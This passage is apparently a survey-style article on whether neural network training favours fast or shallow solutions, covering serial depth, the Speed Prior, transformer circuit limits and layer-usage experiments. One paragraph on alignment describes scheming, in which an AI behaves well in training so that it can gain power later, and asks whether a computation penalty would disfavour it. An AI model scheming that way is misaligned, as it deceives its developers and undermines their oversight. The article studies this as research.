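# Does deep learning favour fast or shallow solutions? The empirical evidence

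## What would it mean for training to prefer fast or shallow solutions?

Deep learning trains a computer to do a task by adjusting the numbers inside a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs match a set of examples. A large network has billions of these numbers, called weights, and many different settings of them reproduce the same training examples but can give very different outputs on new inputs. Training favours some of these settings over others, and people usually describe the favoured ones as "simple". Whether training also favours solutions that need little computation, or only a few sequential steps, is much less settled, partly because people mean different things by the question.

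### How a network computes and learns

Each layer of a network uses its weights to compute weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results on. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each forward pass produces one more token. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Their attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the layers in between process each position separately.

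Each transformer layer reads the list it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer can add almost nothing and leave the total nearly unchanged, so a sixty-layer network can hold a solution that needs only twenty layers.

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the error-reducing adjustments keep making it larger. The error depends on whether the outputs are right, and weight decay depends on the size of the weights. Neither includes a term for how many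 layers the network takes to reach its answer, so any bias towards fast solutions must be a side effect.

Such tendencies are called inductive biases. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) still uses this definition. Mitchell also proved that a learner without any such bias does no better than memorising. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists weight decay and the optimiser (the exact rule for updating the weights) among the many sources of bias in a neural network. Training "prefers" one kind of solution if, when repeated from different random starting weights, it ends at that kind more often than at others that fit the examples equally well.

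### What "fast" could mean inside one network

Unlike two ordinary programs, two solutions in the same standard network can't be ranked by timing them. The hardware carries out every multiplication in every layer, including multiplications by zero, whatever the weights are, so the forward pass takes equally long on inputs of equal length. The claim that training favours fast solutions must therefore refer to something other than the running time of a forward pass, and there are four possible meanings.

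One measure is serial depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only two rounds, since a machine can add the two pairs at the same time. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count depth this way for a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps (multiply, apply the fixed function), the second takes 4 (multiply, two rounds of addition, apply the function) and the output takes 3, for a total of 9. The same method gives Google's Gemma 3 models a depth of at most 4,490 steps for the version with one billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, at the maximum input length. These limits depend only on the architecture, not on the values of the weights, so it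 takes experiments to find out how much of the available depth a particular trained model uses.

Total computation is the number of operations, however much they overlap in time. The hardware again does the same amount whatever solution the network has learned, so the useful quantity is how many of those operations the answer depends on. A shallow solution can still require a lot of computation. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, any function has a circuit no deeper than the length of its input, provided the circuit may be astronomically large, because it can list the right answer for every possible input. Similarly, widening a layer adds many operations but hardly any steps. People do confuse the two quantities. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, treats small models as fast ones in a passage of *Musings on the Speed Prior*, and a commenter replies that the experiments varied only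 the width of the networks.

How long a solution takes to learn has little to do with how long it takes to run. Parity is the standard example of a task whose solution is quick to run but slow to learn. A network is trained to classify strings of n bits by whether an odd number of k particular bits are on, but the k bits are not identified in advance. Once they are known, the calculation is trivial. According to earlier work reviewed in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the number of gradient descent steps needed to find them grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, with a long stretch of no visible progress before a sudden jump.

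For a language model, a fast solution could also be one that writes few tokens before answering. Each token goes back in as input, so a model that writes out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) runs a new forward pass, from the first layer, for every token. Here running time does differ between solutions, because one set of weights may answer after ten tokens and another after ten thousand.

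Developers have mostly added serial steps in this way rather than by stacking layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that the depth available between one readable token and the next has grown slowly across models with public weights, and that none of these models that reason in text exceeds about 17,000 steps. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computation depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looped models are the exception to fixed depth. They send their internal state through the same layers several times, so they could become much deeper without writing anything down.

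### Impossible, disfavoured or merely late

Suppose a researcher trains a network on a task and finds that it never carries out the ten-step procedure that would solve the task in full. The network may have too few layers to implement the procedure. It may be able to implement it, but training usually ends at another solution that fits the examples equally well. Or the researcher may have stopped training before it reached the procedure. All three cases can be described as "networks prefer shallow solutions", but only the second is a preference.

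Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses curve fitting to distinguish hard limits from soft preferences. A model restricted to straight lines cannot represent a bend. A model that can use every power of x up to some high number, with a larger penalty on each higher power, will still fit a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also bend when the data are curved. Wilson argues that this kind of soft preference is generally the better way to get good predictions on new data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), an article about language learning, similarly argues that the inductive bias of large networks depends less on hard limits on what they can represent than on soft constraints within those limits. A network's finite number of layers is therefore weak evidence about which solution it will learn when several would fit.

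Much of the evidence for "simplicity bias" concerns the order in which networks learn. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how networks change during training, reviews experiments in which networks first learn differences between the averages of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. In other experiments, networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper also raises the deflationary possibility that networks simply learn whatever patterns are most common in the data. Simple patterns may happen to be common, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

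The order also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are easy to analyse because they have no nonlinear functions between their layers. Under plain gradient descent, such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first, and the time before it learns each one is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. Under an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, the same network learns all the patterns at once and finishes the weakest first.

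The order in which a network learns solutions can still turn into a preference. If developers stop training when the error is low, they ship whichever solution fitted the examples first. If they continue, a slower-growing solution sometimes replaces it. Evidence of a true preference therefore requires a task with two solutions that fit the training data equally well, a network shown to be able to represent either, and enough training for the slower solution to develop. Few experiments meet all three conditions.

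### Program length, running time and the Speed Prior

The main alternative to the view that training favours fast solutions is that it favours solutions with a short description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down as a program. The length of the shortest such program is the solution's Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it in general, but as Wilson notes, the size of a compressed file of the trained network gives an upper bound. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also count the bits needed to describe the data once you have the solution. A more complex rule that takes 50 extra bits to write down but saves a tenth of a bit per example gives a shorter total description only after 500 examples, so the best compressor moves to more complex rules as data accumulate. "Simple" can also mean other things,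 such as having a small parameter norm (the overall size of the weights), and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the notions in use are not equivalent.

The shortest program for a task can differ from the fastest. Hubinger's example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is a box of bouncing spheres in which, during training, spheres mostly hit their near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, but it needs extra code and fails once the spheres start to mix.

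A prior is a weighting over possibilities that one fixes before seeing any data. Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) and ignores running time altogether, so a short program that runs for a billion years counts as simple. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's cost puts a price on time:

cost = ℓ + log₂ t

where t is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time adds exactly one bit. Because of the logarithm the price is low: a program that runs a million times longer pays about 20 bits more.

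Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this into a full prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and devoted a separate paper to it, *The Speed Prior* (2002). He postulates that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should shrink in proportion to 1/t. An imaginary procedure named GUESS produces outputs with probabilities that fit this postulate. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, and if that takes i tosses, it sets an allowance of 2^i steps. It then runs a random program, tossing the coin to choose each new bit and halving the remaining allowance whenever the program requests another. Doubling the number of steps a program needs halves its probability, because the first heads must come one toss later. Each extra bit of program length halves the probability twice, once because the coin must produce the right bit and once because the allowance is halved.

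Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program the weight 2^(−2ℓ)/t. They propose a variant, 2^(−ℓ)/t, that follows Levin's cost directly. Doubling the time costs one bit under either formula, but an extra bit of program costs two bits under Schmidhuber's. The difference can decide which program wins. Take a slow program of 100 bits that runs for 2^30 steps (about a billion) and a fast one of 115 bits that runs for 2^10 (about a thousand):

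| Cost in bits (lower is better) | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length only (Solomonoff) | 100 | 115 |
| Length plus log time (Levin) | 130 | 125 |
| Twice the length plus log time (Schmidhuber) | 230 | 240 |

Levin's cost gives the fast program 32 times the weight of the slower one, while the Speed Prior gives it about a thousandth of the slower one's weight. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Speed Prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object, not the shortest. This is true in the long run, because as the output grows, the weight share of programs whose running time grows faster falls to zero, but program length still matters a great deal at any fixed output size.

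Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use "speed prior" far more loosely. Hubinger uses it for a class of weightings, some based on the size and depth of circuits and others on the running time and description length of programs. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, treats average steps, maximum steps, circuit size and circuit depth as measures of speed, but concedes that the "fastest" algorithm depends on which of them is minimised. Hubinger makes a similar concession about circuit size, which is itself a kind of description length, since a list of gates is a description. Applying any of these definitions to a trained network requires choosing a substitute for t, usually serial depth or total computation, because t is the same for every solution a standard network can hold.

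Alignment researchers care about the answer because of scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can gain power for other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the argument that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip, beginning with the decision to play along with training. The 2022 post compares this to an employee who, besides doing the job, keeps working out how doing it well might lead to taking the boss's place. If training penalises extra computation, this extra reasoning counts against schemers, but how much it counts depends on whether the penalty falls on total computation or serial depth. Scheming thoughts that run in parallel with the main task, in layers the network already has, add to total computation but may not add to serial depth.

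## Which algorithms can a network of fixed depth learn?

A standard transformer has the same number of layers for every input. A longer input only gives each layer more positions to process. When the input is long enough, some problems therefore need more serial steps than one forward pass can perform, however the model is trained.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, in which simple gates read the input or the outputs of earlier gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer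 with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass.

They assume that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has on the order of log n bits. This is enough to point to any position in the text, but not enough to store the whole text. A quantity with c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so three levels of gates can compute any function of it by listing every case. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which threshold gates can do in some fixed number of levels, s. Each transformer layer then takes 9 + 2s levels, and a transformer with d layers takes

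3 + (9 + 2s)d

levels in total. The input length doesn't appear in the formula.

Under the standard assumption that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can decide in one pass, for every input, whether a given grammar generates a given string or whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. If TC0 is smaller than NP, which is also a standard assumption, no such transformer can decide in one pass, for every logical formula, whether it has a solution.

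The theorem applies only to inputs beyond some unspecified length, so a transformer may still solve all of these problems on short inputs. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale will face similar limits. They also mention the possibility that the limit helps learning by narrowing the set of solutions, but say they have no evidence for it.

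### Eight permutations in three levels

Many problems that look sequential have a shallow solution. Suppose someone shuffles five cards eight times, and each shuffle is a known permutation, p₁ to p₈. The obvious way to find the overall permutation is to combine p₁ with p₂, then combine the result with p₃, and so on, which takes seven steps in a row. But the grouping doesn't affect the answer, so a parallel machine can work in pairs:

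| Level | Compositions done at the same time | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁p₂, p₃p₄, p₅p₆, p₇p₈ | 4 |
| 2 | p₁…p₄, p₅…p₈ | 2 |
| 3 | p₁…p₈ | 1 |

Combining eight shuffles takes seven compositions whether you add them one at a time or repeatedly combine neighbouring pairs, but pairing reduces the serial depth from seven to three. For 1,024 shuffles, it reduces the depth from 1,023 to ten.

In other versions of the problem, the shallow method does more work. If the task is only to find where the top card ends up, the sequential method can follow that card through the shuffles with eight lookups. The paired method has to combine later shuffles before it knows where the card will be, so it works out what happens to every position, which can take up to 35 lookups (seven compositions of five lookups each). If the task asks for the running result after every shuffle, the sequential method still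 needs seven compositions, while a three-level method needs 12. On such tasks, a bias towards few serial steps and a bias towards little total computation would favour different solutions.

Pairing still needs more levels as the input grows, but the number of levels grows very slowly. The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a fixed-depth method for it would make TC0 and NC1 equal. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) listed the question as open in September 2026. The status of such questions can now change quickly. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how AI systems proved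 in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

He and colleagues use the difference between the classes to work out when a transformer can solve a task without chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. Any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times can't exceed the ceiling, regardless of how the model was trained. Padding the input with filler tokens doesn't help, since it makes the computation wider but no deeper. For long products of elements of A5, a group of 60 permutations of five objects, the ceiling is the accuracy of random guessing, assuming a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

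They then trained small transformers on this task without a chain of thought, supplying the correct running product at every position. Two-layer networks kept track of about the first 8 permutations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110, on inputs of up to 128 permutations. If each layer did only one composition, the networks would have reached 3, 5 and 9, so they must have learned to do several per layer. Four-layer networks that wrote down the running product after each permutation solved every length tested. The later discussion of written reasoning explains why.

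### Transformers that learn parallel shortcuts

An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. A parity counter, for example, has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. Running an automaton on T symbols takes T updates in a row. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) looks for solutions whose depth grows more slowly than T and calls them shortcuts.

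They proved that a number of layers proportional to log T is always enough for a transformer, which can compose the update rules much as in the card example. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. Parity needs only one, in which attention counts the 1s and the rest of the layer checks whether the count is odd. It takes two layers to track a robot that moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. More generally, a fixed depth is enough for every automaton that breaks down into simple counters and resettable memory cells. The layers can be very wide, though, since Liu and colleagues' general construction allows their size to grow faster than exponentially with the number of states.

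To see whether gradient descent finds such solutions, they trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The training data covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks couldn't memorise them all. For every automaton, including the permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences from the same distribution. This doesn't conflict with the TC0 limit, which only applies to long enough inputs. More complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training went on.

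The networks did much worse on inputs unlike those in training. In the parity task, about half of the training symbols were 1s, and accuracy dropped as the share of 1s in the test sequences moved away from half. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the network counts the 1s and then relies on a memorised table of which counts are odd, so it has no reliable entry for counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than the training ones. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that update an internal state one symbol at a time, stayed perfect on both tests. A recurrent solution only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and both cases come up constantly in training.

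Researchers use "shortcut" to mean either a shallow algorithm or a misleading pattern in the data. A counting algorithm for parity is correct if the network can identify odd numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that a partly learned version of this algorithm can fail in the same way as a misleading pattern.

These experiments don't show that training prefers shallow solutions. A network with 16 layers can't make 100 updates at one per layer, so it had to find a shortcut or fail. When Liu and colleagues let transformers write down intermediate states and biased their attention towards recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step solution, which also worked on longer sequences.

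Gradient descent also misses some shallow solutions. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks without a chain of thought on two other groups of 60 elements, both with a ceiling of 100%. On addition modulo 60, where the order of the elements doesn't matter, the networks solved inputs of length 128. On A4 × Z5, where the order does matter, they got a quarter of the answers right. A network would get that score by working out everything that depends only on how many times each element appears, which narrows the 60 candidates to four, and then guessing. He and colleagues conclude that training doesn't find the shallow circuit for the rest. But the ceiling allows for any fixed depth, so it doesn't by itself show that four layers are enough.

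### Look-ahead that doubles with each layer

Searching a graph seems to need many sequential steps, since a searcher has to try a branch, hit a dead end and go back. Depth-first search does this by moving to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise returning to the previous node. A transformer can carry it out by writing one move per token, in which case the number of layers determines how much it can compute before each move.

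Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, showed in November 2026 that a transformer with k layers, for any k of at least three, can check whether a candidate move leads to the target within a look-ahead of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, counting the move itself. Three layers give a look-ahead of 2, five layers give 5 and ten layers give 129. In their construction the network stores, for every edge, the set of nodes within reach of each end. An added layer replaces each set with everything in reach of its members, which doubles the radius. It does this for all edges at once, including those the search will never visit, so here too the network saves serial steps by doing extra work in parallel.

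The exponential result is about what weights can represent, and Ma and Sojoudi chose those weights by hand. Their proof about training covers only two-layer networks with a fixed first layer and carefully arranged data. Those networks learn ordinary depth-first search and apply it to unseen graphs, but the proof doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find the doubling method in deeper networks. The look-ahead test only checks whether the target is in range, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest path.

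*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on a simpler task. Given a list of links, such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, and a starting point, the network had to find the node a certain number of links away. Three layers can follow only two links if the first joins the two ends of each link and each later layer follows one link, but they can follow more by merging chains at many positions at the same time. Under the paper's model of how information moves, the maximum for L attention layers is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 links, depending on the order of the list. For three layers this is three or four links, and a trained three-layer network with large enough internal vectors reached the predicted maximum. A solution with many logical steps may therefore need only a few layers.

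### Algorithmic capture

In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) make the most direct theoretical case that training disfavours slow algorithms. To distinguish a network that has learned a procedure from one that interpolates between familiar examples, they make the problems larger and see how much extra training the network needs.

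Let T be the size of a problem, such as the number of tokens in a list or nodes in a graph. A transformer captures a task if, for every sufficiently small error rate δ, there are a starting size T₀ and two constants P₀ and C₀ such that the following works for every T of at least T₀:

1. Train the network on P₀ examples of size up to T₀.
2. Fine-tune it on C₀·log(T/T₀) more examples of size up to T.
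3. The network now answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − δ of random problems of size T.

Because the allowance is logarithmic, it grows by only a constant number of examples each time the problem size doubles. Going from 50 tokens to 10,000 takes between seven and eight doublings. Davidovich and Ringel would ideally cap the extra examples at a fixed number for all sizes, but they found this too strict in practice, because attention spreads out over longer inputs and even a correctly learned method may need some recalibration. If the allowance grew like a power of T instead, the network could learn the task again at each size.

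They then ask how slow a captured task can be, measured by the running time of an algorithm that solves all but a fraction δ of random problems correctly. Their bounds therefore concern total computation on typical cases, whereas TC0 concerns serial depth and requires correctness on every case.

The argument uses infinitely wide transformers, which are easier to analyse and can represent essentially any function. In one standard limit, such a network's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training example. A computer can estimate each similarity by random sampling, with about T³ operations per sample. If the network has captured a task, it needed few examples, so computing this sum solves the task in roughly T³ steps. The network therefore cannot capture a task that has no algorithm that fast. This bound depends heavily on the small number of examples.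 If the fine-tuning allowance grew as T^κ, the bound would loosen to about T^(3+2κ).

Davidovich and Ringel get a tighter bound, roughly T², by assuming that a finite network approaches the infinite one quickly enough as its width increases. One forward pass of the finite network, which takes about T² operations, can replace the sampling. Under this assumption, the bound also covers networks whose internal features change substantially during training. They support the assumption with a proof for a related training method but note that nobody has fully explored how well it holds on inputs much larger than those used in training.

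They also tested six tasks on finite networks. The running times below are for standard algorithms, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Layers | Running time | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction: find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it | 2 | T | Yes |
| Sorting a list | 2 | T log T | Yes |
| Finding a three-letter string | 3 | T | On average, but runs varied |
| Length of the shortest path between two nodes | 4, plus a deeper network | T log T | No |
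| Minimum cut: the fewest links to remove to separate two nodes | 4 and 40 | T² log T | No |
| Context-free parsing: does a grammar generate this string? | 12 | T³ | No |

(The paper is inconsistent about whether the deeper shortest-path network had 40 layers or 4.)

Davidovich and Ringel conclude that transformers have an inductive bias that disfavours slower algorithms. The results at the two ends of the table fit this, but those in the middle don't. Sorting and shortest path have about the same running time, but the networks captured only sorting. They failed at both graph tasks, although both are within even the tighter bound, which ignores logarithmic factors. The bound therefore doesn't explain two of the three failures. As Davidovich and Ringel acknowledge, an upper bound doesn't guarantee that networks capture everything below it.

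It explains the parsing failure only under the extra assumption. The textbook parsing algorithm takes about T³ steps, which the looser bound allows. Excluding parsing requires the T² bound, and also requires that no algorithm can parse typical strings from this grammar in about T² steps.

Serial depth may distinguish sorting from shortest path better than running time does. Sorting is in TC0. Finding the length of a path also reveals whether two nodes are connected. If TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, as most researchers expect, no fixed-depth transformer can decide connectivity for all large graphs. This theorem doesn't settle whether depth explains the experimental results, because the experiments used random graphs of modest size and allowed some errors. More layers should help if depth is the limit, yet the 40-layer network still failed on minimum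 cut. That could reflect a real bias or just the difficulty of training very deep networks.

The training procedures also differed between tasks, which could explain some of the contrast between sorting and shortest path. For induction, sorting, string matching and parsing, Davidovich and Ringel increased the problem size in small steps and fine-tuned at each size. For the two graph tasks, they trained on the whole range of sizes at once.

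Even if the experiments matched the bound perfectly, they wouldn't establish a speed prior. Schmidhuber's speed prior penalises every doubling of the running time, whereas the capture bound is a single cut-off that treats tasks needing T steps and tasks needing 1,000·T steps the same way. The bound also applies to tasks, so it doesn't distinguish between two solutions to the same task. A network that sorted a list by a needlessly slow method would satisfy the bound as long as some fast method existed.

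Davidovich and Ringel suspect that the restriction is tighter than running time alone suggests. They conjecture that infinitely wide transformers put most of their weight on "rather simple sparse functions". If that is why the graph tasks fail, the bias is towards a kind of simplicity, and it favours fast algorithms only when they are also simple.

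## Do deep image classifiers settle on the fewest layers that work?

Davidovich and Ringel's experiments compared different tasks, but testing for a preference requires one task that networks can solve at several depths. Small image benchmarks are convenient for this. If eight layers are enough to fit the training images, a twenty-layer network could spread the work over all twenty layers or finish it in the earlier ones. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) tests which of these happens and provides the most direct evidence that training favours shallow solutions.

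### The first layer that sorts the classes

They measure depth with a very simple classifier. Take the outputs of layer i for all the training images, and average them within each class to get a centre for each class. Then assign every image to the class with the nearest centre, which means choosing the class c that minimises

‖fᵢ(x) − μᵢ(c)‖

where fᵢ(x) is the layer's output for image x and μᵢ(c) is the centre of class c. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule gets at most a fraction ε of the training images wrong. If no layer passes, the effective depth is the full depth of the network.

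The main experiments used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. After an initial stage that shrinks the image, each network had L layers of identical shape. Galanti and colleagues trained networks with different values of L on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained each network for 500 passes through the data, using weight decay.

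On CIFAR-10, in every network with eight or more layers, the eighth layer and all later ones sorted the training images by class almost perfectly. Galanti and colleagues, whose counts run one below the layer numbers, put the effective depth of these networks at 7. Allowing 2% errors gives an effective depth of 5 for a ten-layer network, but at any given tolerance the effective depth hardly changed as the networks got deeper. Fully connected networks showed a similar pattern. Under the minimal depth hypothesis, which generalises from these results, each dataset has some depth L₀ such that any deeper network trained by gradient descent with weight decay separates the classes by about layer L₀.

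This comes closer than most experiments to showing a real preference, because the deeper networks had room to separate the classes in later layers and were trained for a long time. But the data don't support calling the depth "minimal". Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that separation may be possible at a lower depth than the one they found. Finding the true minimum would require searching all possible weights, so they estimate it by training shallower networks. This only shows what training can find, and a four-layer solution might exist that gradient descent never reaches.

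Also, effective depth measures serial depth rather than total computation, and it does so only if the layers after the seventh do nothing important.

### Memorised labels take more layers

Galanti and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. No general rule predicts a random label, so a network can fit it only by memorising that image.

| Dataset and network | Tolerance | Correct labels | Some random labels |
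|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 layers, 50 channels | 1% | 5 | 10 (2% random) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers, 400 channels | 2% | 5 | 6 (10% or 25% random) |

Memorising seems to take more layers than recognising. If so, a bias towards shallow solutions would favour general rules over memorised answers.

The jump on MNIST is less dramatic than it looks, however. Suppose layer 5 still sorts every correctly labelled digit. A 3 that carries the label 8 sits among the other 3s, so the nearest-centre rule counts it as an error. When 2% of the labels are random, these errors are enough to exceed a 1% tolerance. The measured depth then rises to whichever later layer moves the mislabelled images to their assigned classes, even if the network does nothing more for the other 98%. Galanti and colleagues noticed that nearest-centre classifiers at intermediate layers tended to withstand random labels better than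 the finished network did, which fits the idea that early layers compute general features and later layers add the exceptions.

On CIFAR-10, memorising up to a quarter of the labels took only one extra layer. Those networks were eight times wider, so the depth needed to memorise labels may depend a lot on width, although the two experiments also used different images. In both experiments, the networks used later layers when the training examples required it, so effective depth is not a fixed limit on what a network will learn.

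Galanti and colleagues used the idea to predict test error. They guess an error rate, randomly relabel that share of a second batch of data, and check whether a network as shallow as the trained one could fit both batches together. If it couldn't, the trained network probably makes few mistakes. This gave an upper limit of 10% for MNIST, where the actual error was 0.75%, and between 53% and 66% for CIFAR-10, where it was about 27%. These limits are loose, but the older formulas they tried gave limits in the thousands or far higher, which are useless because an error rate can't exceed 1 (100%).

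### What the remaining layers do

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, used a different measure and looked more closely at the later layers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from one layer's output, at every layer. They recorded the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

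| Network | Dataset | End of extractor | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 36% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 42% |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional, with skip connections) | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 85% |

The results for fully connected networks and VGGs agree with the minimal depth hypothesis. Fully connected networks of different depths all had an extractor of about four layers, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 both needed seven layers on CIFAR-10. But ResNet-18 took 13 layers on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 took 20, so the deeper ResNet used more layers for the same task. This matters because the transformers behind language models have skip connections, as ResNets do.

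The tunnel layers squeeze each class into a tighter cluster and discard other information, until the number of independent directions in the data is close to the number of classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, accuracy fell sharply. This drop doesn't prove that classification depends on the squeezing, because a layer with random weights could scramble its input, and a VGG network has no connections that bypass a layer. Two other experiments suggest that classification doesn't depend on it. Shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the original, as long as they were no shorter than its extractor. And when the researchers trained a network on one set of five classes and then on another, swapping the two tunnels had almost no effect (92.0% accuracy on the first task with its own tunnel, 92.5% with the other).

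The squeezing also tends to make features less useful for recognising new kinds of image. Features from just before the tunnel usually worked better for this than features from the end of it. If training simply minimised computation, we wouldn't expect it to put so much processing into layers that the task doesn't need and that make the features less useful elsewhere.

The extractor also grew longer with the number of classes, but not with the number of training images. Most of this evidence comes from images of only 32 × 32 pixels. In an example from *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), the same 17-layer architecture had a tunnel spanning layers 9 to 16 on images of this size, but only layers 13 to 16 on images of 224 × 224 pixels.

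### Short paths through residual networks

Transformers inherited their residual stream from ResNets. Module i of a ResNet computes

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

so a signal can either pass through fᵢ or skip it. A network with n modules has 2ⁿ possible paths from input to output, and most of them pass through about half the modules. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argue that such a network works like a large committee of shallower ones.

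Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 modules on CIFAR-10 and then deleted modules. Removing a single module made no noticeable difference, unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing ten modules from the ResNet raised its error from about 6% to around 20%, roughly tripling the number of mistakes, although they call this a slight drop in performance.

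Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient, the signal used to update the weights, reaches the start of the network along paths of each length. It shrank exponentially with the number of modules on the path. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths because most are longer. They then retrained the network using a random 23 of the 54 modules at each step, which kept the typical path to 11 or 12 modules. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference small enough to be chance.

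Of all the results on image networks, this one offers the most plausible mechanism for a bias against serial depth. If the gradient fades along long paths, training has little signal for building a procedure in which each step depends on the one before. This bias would not extend to total computation.

One weakness of the committee picture is that the paths aren't separate computations. Each fᵢ receives the sum of everything before it, and because fᵢ isn't linear, its output for that sum isn't the total of its outputs for each part. The gradient measures how small changes travel through the network, not how many steps the answer depends on. The retraining experiment shows that training can do without long paths. But it dropped modules at random only during training, and all 54 are in place afterwards, so it doesn't show that the finished network computes its answer in a dozen steps.

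CIFAR-10 may just not need many steps. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes networks with several functions side by side in each module. A 14-layer version had an error of 6.42%, against 6.61% and 6.37% for two kinds of 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights. An 8-layer version was somewhat worse, at 7.37%. When 14 layers do as well as 110, relying on a few layers doesn't mean missing a better but slower method. None of these image experiments test whether training would avoid a long procedure on a task that needed one.

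### Is low rank a bias against depth?

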